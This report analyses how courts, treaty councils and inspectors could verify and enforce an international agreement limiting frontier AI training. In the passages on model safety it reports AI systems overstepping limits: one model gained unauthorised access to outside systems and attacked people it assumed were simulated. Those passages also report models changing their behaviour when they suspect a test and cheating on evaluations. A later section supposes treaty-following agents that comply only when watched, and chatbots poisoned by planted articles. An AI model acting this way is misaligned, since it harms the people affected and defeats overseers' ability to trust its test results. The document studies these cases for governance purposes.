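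| It has no secret data centre | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now | Nobody knows how often these would work |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on technology and three on people. They think each could eventually be enough by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of research. They estimate that one possible exception, a secure processor that monitors an existing AI chip, could take less than two years to design and test.

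Inspectors could use compute accounting to check for a banned training run without watching every calculation. They would add up the hours the chips had been available and subtract the hours they could account for. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and a data centre has 50,000 chips, which gives it 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour and inspectors have confirmed what the chips did for 50 million chip-hours, the remaining 58 million could supply about 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little for a banned run.

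This conclusion depends on how efficiently the developer used its chips. If its engineers got 50% more computation out of each chip, the unexplained time could supply 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to break the limit. Experts for the two governments could argue about that figure for months. A developer could also combine unexplained time at several sites, so a low total at one data centre would be weak evidence of compliance. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run.

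Showing that a banned run was possible would not prove that it took place, so under the ordinary burden of proof the claimant would probably lose. The drafters could avoid this by requiring each state to account for, say, 90% of its chip-hours. A state that accounted for less would then be in breach even if no one could prove a banned run.

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed within the treaty's compute limit, but others would still have to work out whether that limit reduced the risk. A tribunal could enforce the limit without answering that question, as the ICJ did with the river commission's standards.

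### Whether a model is "safe"

A treaty might instead require that models be "safe" or that safeguards be "adequate". A tribunal could not decide this just by asking whether anyone had defeated the safeguards. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers found some way around the protections of every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Experts could disagree about whether those results show adequate progress or failure.

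The results also depend on how testers set up the test and how many times they run it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended limits in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If every run carried the same independent risk, a laboratory that ran the test only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its general-release models. A government defending the company could fairly argue that the test did not represent the product customers used.

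Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in one in 96% of cases. Anthropic, using a different measure, found signs in 43% of its own audit transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which a court would most need to know.

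The two percentages are compatible, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. But lawyers could use them to support very different claims about how far to trust the results. AISI and Anthropic have already disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested.

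Bad behaviour in a test is probably stronger evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A court could follow that advice and give less weight to good behaviour by a model that had recognised the test.

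Some test scores may also be too high because the model cheated. AISI treats its own counts of cheating as minimum estimates, since the monitor can miss cases. A court might sometimes have no independent results to consider, because testing by AISI is voluntary. Jones reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release.

### Evidence that a government keeps secret

Most of the evidence about a model would be in its developer's records, and even an honest search can miss something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts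 and found no other cases as serious. A foreign government could not have run that search itself, and a less willing company might have stopped after the first search.

Courts can use indirect evidence and expert findings when direct proof is missing. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the ICJ allowed it to rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area. Three naval experts examined whether lookouts on the coast could have seen minelaying. In 1949 the judges concluded from the experts' findings and Albania's close watch on the strait that Albania must have known about the mines. By similar reasoning, a government that closely monitored its data centres would find it hard to deny knowing about a very large training run.

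The Court was more cautious in the same case when Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy. The judges did not hold the refusal against Britain. In Bosnia's genocide case in 2007, the Court also declined to order Serbia to hand over uncensored minutes of its wartime defence council, a decision that many lawyers criticised. The Court can ask for documents and formally record a refusal, but it cannot search an office or seize a server.

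A closed hearing would keep out the press and the public but not the opposing government, which in an AI case may be the party most interested in the secrets. The claimant might have secrets too. If it learned about an illegal training run from a spy or an intercepted message, it might rather lose the case than reveal the source. The same fear of exposing sources made it harder for the United States and Russia to settle their missile dispute.

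Other tribunals have found partial solutions. In the Airbus and Boeing cases, WTO panels let approved people read the most sensitive business information only in secure rooms. In a boundary arbitration between Guyana and Suriname, the arbitrators appointed an independent expert to review disputed archive files. For AI, inspectors might run an agreed test inside protected hardware, so that both governments learn the result but neither sees the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep a well-resourced state out.

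A treaty could also discourage states from withholding evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, or presuming that the state is hiding a more serious one. The first option seems safer. Judges could establish a refusal within days, but they could be wrong to presume an illegal training run from it, because the government may have legitimate secrets to protect.

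### Which facts a tribunal could find itself

| Duty | Who should establish the facts | What judges could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Report a training run in advance | The tribunal, from documents | Whether the report was late or incomplete |
| Admit inspectors | The tribunal, from the inspectors' account | Whether the state had a valid excuse |
| Keep chips at declared sites | Inspectors | Whether a discrepancy breaks the treaty |
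| Stay below a compute limit | Inspectors, using compute accounting | Which runs count towards the limit |
| Maintain "adequate" safeguards | A technical body, using tests agreed in advance | Whether the developer met the agreed standard and the government enforced it |
| Release no "unsafe" model | A technical body | Very little, unless the treaty defines "unsafe" |

A technical body would need to keep updating its tests, since a standard written for one generation of models might not cover the dangers of the next. Member states would have to agree to each revision or let the body decide by majority, which some might resist.

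The body could make mistakes, and a government would want a way to challenge them. Judges could review the body's findings without repeating the technical work. They could ask whether it had given the accused state a fair chance to respond and whether its reasoning was coherent and supported by respectable evidence, a test that Mangel reports from WTO disputes over risk assessments. Reading one technical report and the state's objections might take weeks, whereas the governments in the whaling case spent 21 months on their written arguments.

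## Dispute clauses proposed for an AI treaty, tested on one alleged violation

A court can review a technical body's findings only if a treaty creates the body and gives the court jurisdiction. Researchers have drafted treaties and proposed procedures for frontier AI. They disagree mainly about who should decide whether a state has broken its promise: the two leading AI powers, a larger council, national safety institutes, arbitrators or the AI systems.

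### A council of two members

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit.

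Under Article XI of the draft, a government with a concern notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge this within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council to decide. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military force. The article gives no role to a court or arbitrators.

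The Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and its voting rules make no exception for a member accused of a violation. Each government could therefore block a finding against itself, or a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which also needs consensus. Even if the accused government agreed to an inspection, the inspectors would still need its approval.

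Scher and colleagues took these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, but they reversed that default.

The draft is much stricter about declared sites, where an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it could start. Either government could therefore block training at a declared site, but one government's veto could also block the inspection of a hidden site, where a state would be more likely to cheat.

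This arrangement could work well against a smaller country, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the United States and China agreed to inspect it. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as reflecting who holds power over AI, and they expect both governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. That is realistic, but it leaves nobody to decide a dispute between the two governments.

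*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same dispute articles but a council of fifteen, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. The council would decide by majority, without vetoes, so an accused great power could not block a decision alone. It could still vote in its own case and reject proposed inspectors. The quorum is ten, so six members could prevent a decision by staying away.

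The United States and China have both accepted a stricter rule for chemical weapons than one that would let a majority of other governments send inspectors into their data centres. Many people would doubt that either country would agree to the data centre rule, and no government has ever used the chemical weapons rule against them.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any party to take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. That party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

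The attacker would not need the Council's permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was disproportionate.

The draft also sets a lower threshold for force than its definition of superintelligence suggests. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it. An unauthorised run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would trigger that presumption. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model.

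The legal basis is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. Their usual test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might eventually contribute to a dangerous system would not normally meet this test. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel said would produce weapons.

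Scher and colleagues cite later attacks as precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These attacks show that governments use force against weapons programmes they fear, but not that the law allows it.

A state's consent could affect whether an attack on it was lawful. A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. By joining the AI treaty, a state would arguably have agreed to Article XII in advance. But it might withdraw that consent when an attack was imminent, and a treaty cannot override the Charter's ban on aggression. The draft also permits attacks on states that never joined and so never consented. Security Council authorisation would be the safest legal route, but a permanent member could veto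 it.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments would attack anyway if they thought superintelligence was near, and that written conditions make deterrence clearer and abuse easier to identify. The point about deterrence is reasonable, but the conditions would do little to restrain a government that could declare an emergency and then block the review.

### Safety institutes, framework conventions and certification

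Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a less drastic treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would check the models and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Such a network would have expertise that a council of diplomats lacks, but it would have trouble acting independently. Scholefield and colleagues report that some tests require security clearance and access to a model's inner workings, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept that institute's results, and in a dispute much of the evidence would come from the accused government's own staff.

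The treaty would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe one researcher, Righetti, who wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, and two others, Miotti and Wasil, who want the developer to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". In a doubtful case, training would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's. Miotti and Wasil's rule suits AI better in one respect, because the developer holds most of the evidence. But no one yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a rival government could use the rule to stop almost any project.

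Villalobos and Maas, whose work the same review discusses, prefer a framework convention, in which governments begin with general duties and add detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. They recommend agreeing on the list of protocols, a timetable and the means of verification at the start. A framework convention might bring in governments that are not ready for a compute limit. But a tribunal would have little to enforce until governments adopted a protocol with such a limit. A state could also leave a protocol and stay in the convention, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol.

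A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. An International AI Organisation would certify countries that regulate their developers properly. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their own certificates. Each government could apply this penalty at its own border, without depending on the Security Council.

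The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. Four Asian governments complained to the WTO. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries. The United States made its rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body approved them in 2001. An AI certificate would probably have a better chance at the WTO if countries could earn it with different laws that achieved the same result.

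The harder problem is economic. If the organisation withdrew the American certificate, other members would have to restrict the AI products that many of their own companies use, so they would be tempted to find that the United States still complied.

### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent some violations by changing the behavior of governments' AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an instruction breached a particular treaty. If an official told it to set up a banned training run, it would refuse, so there would be no violation for a tribunal to address.

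The agent would have to interpret the treaty to know when to refuse. It would apply the ordinary legal rules of interpretation, considering the usual meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose and how the parties have since applied it. Its conclusion would guide its own conduct but would not bind a court or another state. An American agent might decide that a second training run counts towards the compute limit while a Chinese agent decides it does not, perhaps because they rely on different language versions of the treaty. The proposal leaves final authority over such disagreements with independent human experts.

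The agents would consider how states have applied the treaty, so a government might also try to influence them by flooding the internet with false accounts of that practice. A pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts has already published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. The treaty's members could reduce this risk by keeping an official archive and making the agents rely on it.

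Cheating would be harder to prevent. An agent might follow the treaty only when it predicted that someone would check, or justify a violation with legal arguments too sophisticated for its supervisors to see through. A government could also give the work to an unrestricted agent. The proposal deals mainly with agents that states deploy, but private companies do most frontier training, so governments would need national laws to extend it to them.

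One part of the proposal would be useful even without such agents. If a government's AI agent broke a treaty, the government might argue that it was not responsible because no official had ordered the violation. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the conduct should count as the state's own, because the state instructs the agent, supplies its computing power and can switch it off. The article recommends writing this into the treaty so that a tribunal would not have to decide whether rules written for human officials also cover software.

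### Arbitration for governments and companies

A group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation in Beijing. The proposal calls for "binding channels for dispute resolution" among governments, companies, researchers and the public. It also recommends joint emergency measures, such as suspending dangerous experiments and freezing money.

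Contributors to the proposal included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies. Their support is mildly encouraging, given China's usual resistance to international judges, but it does not commit the Chinese government. The proposal is modeled on the WTO's dispute system, whose appeals court the United States has kept closed since 2019. Letting companies bring claims would also revive the complaint that led governments to leave investor-state arbitration.

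### One alleged violation

Suppose state A learns from an engineer that state B has secretly begun a training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, using 1,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips would take about two years to do that much computation. B has 62.5 times as many, so it would finish in about 12 days. At the draft's 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $31 million, which most governments could afford.

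B could choose a different number of chips. More chips would finish sooner but would be easier to find:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily others could find the site |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 234 days | Possibly very hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

The outcome would also depend on which treaty applied. The run would break the MIRI draft's limit. But PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes to start regulating only at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Tolga Bilge's plan would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP.

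Even a clear numerical limit can cause a dispute if it changes. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits for thirty days in urgent cases, so a training run could be legal when it started and illegal a week later. The treaty should therefore state whether a new limit applies to runs already under way.

To test each procedure under the most favorable conditions, this section assumes that the treaty contains the necessary clause, that B has accepted it, and that A complains on the day the run starts.

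| Procedure | Earliest useful step | Share of the run finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ, without a hearing | Interim order after 1 day | 9% |
| ICJ, with a hearing | Interim order after 18 days | All of it |
| WTO-style panel, urgent case | Request for a panel after 20 days | All of it |
| Treaty council, immediate inspection | Inspectors enter after 1 day | 9% |
| Treaty council, after B has explained itself | Inspectors enter after 6 days | 51% |
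| Chip licences that lapse after 30 days | Chips stop after 30 days | All of it |
| Chip licences that lapse after 7 days | Chips stop after 7 days | 60% |

### At the International Court of Justice

The ICJ could act in time, at least in theory. In March 1999, about a day after Germany applied, it ordered the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The judges issued the order without a hearing, but Arizona still executed him the same day.

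The judges would probably hesitate to move that fast against B. Nobody disputed that Arizona had scheduled an execution, whereas B would deny that the training run existed. A's best evidence would come from the engineer, and A couldn't show it to the judges without also showing it to B. The Court would therefore want to hear both governments. Ukraine's case against Russia took 18 days to reach an interim order. At that pace, an order against B would come six days after its training run had ended.

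A late order could still require B to preserve its computer records and not to use or copy the model. B could easily hide a copy, since the weights would fit on a portable drive. The records might help A win a final judgment a few years later, but the judges would have to find a remedy for a model that B might have copied many times. If B were a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any attempt to enforce the judgment.

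### Before a WTO-style panel

A case under WTO rules would fail even sooner, because B would finish its run while the two governments were still talking. Even in urgent cases, such as disputes over perishable goods, the complainant has to wait 20 days before it can ask for a panel.

The remedy would be no better, because WTO rules do not penalise past breaches. B could reply that it had stopped training on the twelfth day, and it would keep the model.

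### Before a treaty council

Under the MIRI draft, A could ask for a challenge inspection at once, without waiting five days for B's explanation. If the Council agreed the same day, inspectors could enter the site a day later.

The draft makes it a violation to keep more than 16 H100s outside a declared site, so inspectors could prove a violation by finding the 1,000 chips, without working out what the chips had been calculating. The chips would also be much harder to hide than the model. While waiting to enter the site, officials could search vehicles leaving it, and they could find the chips even after the run had ended. The Council could then make B give up the hardware, though it could not be sure of recovering the model.

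All of this depends on who B is. If B were a smaller country, the United States and China could approve the inspection together. If B were one of those two, its vote against the inspection would block it. A could stop selling chips to B, but that would not end the run in time. A could also attack the data centre, and the draft would not require it to try sanctions first, because a 12-day run is plainly "time-sensitive". The consensus rule would therefore leave an attack, the most dangerous response, as the only one that could work quickly.

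The fifteen-member council proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would do better. B could not block the vote alone, but it might reject every inspector the agency proposed. The drafters could prevent this by making each member approve a list of inspectors when it joins. They could also bar the accused from voting and let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. B might still refuse to let inspectors in, but everyone would know within a day.

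### With automatic penalties

Automatic penalties would avoid the vote. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. Their main draft requires neither.

If the chips needed a new licence every 30 days, B could finish its run on one licence. Weekly licences might stop the run after 60% of the work. With 10,000 chips, however, B would need only 28 hours, so stopping it would require daily licences, and few governments would let foreign rivals decide every day whether their data centres could operate.

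B could also use older chips without locks. The penalty would then have to apply to its legal data centres, which could deter B beforehand but would not interrupt the secret run. Scher and colleagues think engineers would need two to five years to develop locks that a capable state could not secretly defeat. Fitting them to chips already in use might take another year or two.

Someone or something must trigger the penalty. If a complaint alone were enough, A could abuse the rule, but requiring an inspectors' report would bring back the problem of access. An automatic monitoring system would avoid both problems, but it would make mistakes.

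Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system monitors 200 sites, one of which is carrying out a banned run. It detects 90% of banned runs and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. On average, it would flag about four innocent sites, so only about 18% of flags would be correct. If the treaty required a second, independent check with the same error rates to confirm each flag, about 91% of confirmed flags would be correct, but the system would detect only 81% of banned runs.

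A fairer trigger might be a state's failure to account for its chips. Under the MIRI draft, owners must switch off their chips if the technical body cannot verify how they use them. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could also exempt themselves from this rule.

### Enforcement by other states

If B ignored an ICJ ruling against it, even governments that the secret run had not injured might be able to take countermeasures. This depends on whether Garay and colleagues are right that defying the Court wrongs every state.

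Critics of such collective measures fear that powerful states will punish their rivals and call it law enforcement. Waiting for a ruling addresses much of that objection, because judges rather than the punishing states would decide who broke the law, but a final judgment against B might take four years. Extending the argument to interim orders would make it more useful, but a government could then face sanctions before the Court had decided whether it had done anything wrong.

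Trade law could also hinder enforcement. In 2006 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Mexico's claim that it could tax certain soft drinks to make the United States honour another trade agreement. A country that stopped exports to B to enforce an ICJ ruling might face the same objection. The parties to an AI treaty could agree in advance not to bring WTO complaints against one another over such measures, but this would not bind countries outside the treaty.

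The objection about unequal power is weaker for AI in one respect, because the chip industry gives a few smaller states unusual influence. Scher and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the market for specialised memory. If B were a middle-sized country without its own chip industry, a few governments could cut off most of its future chip supply.

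They would have less influence over China, because the Netherlands already blocks sales of ASML's most advanced machines to Chinese buyers and China is building its own industry. They could put pressure on the United States but probably would not, because they rely on it for defence. In either case, B's existing chips would keep working for several years, long enough for many more 12-day runs.
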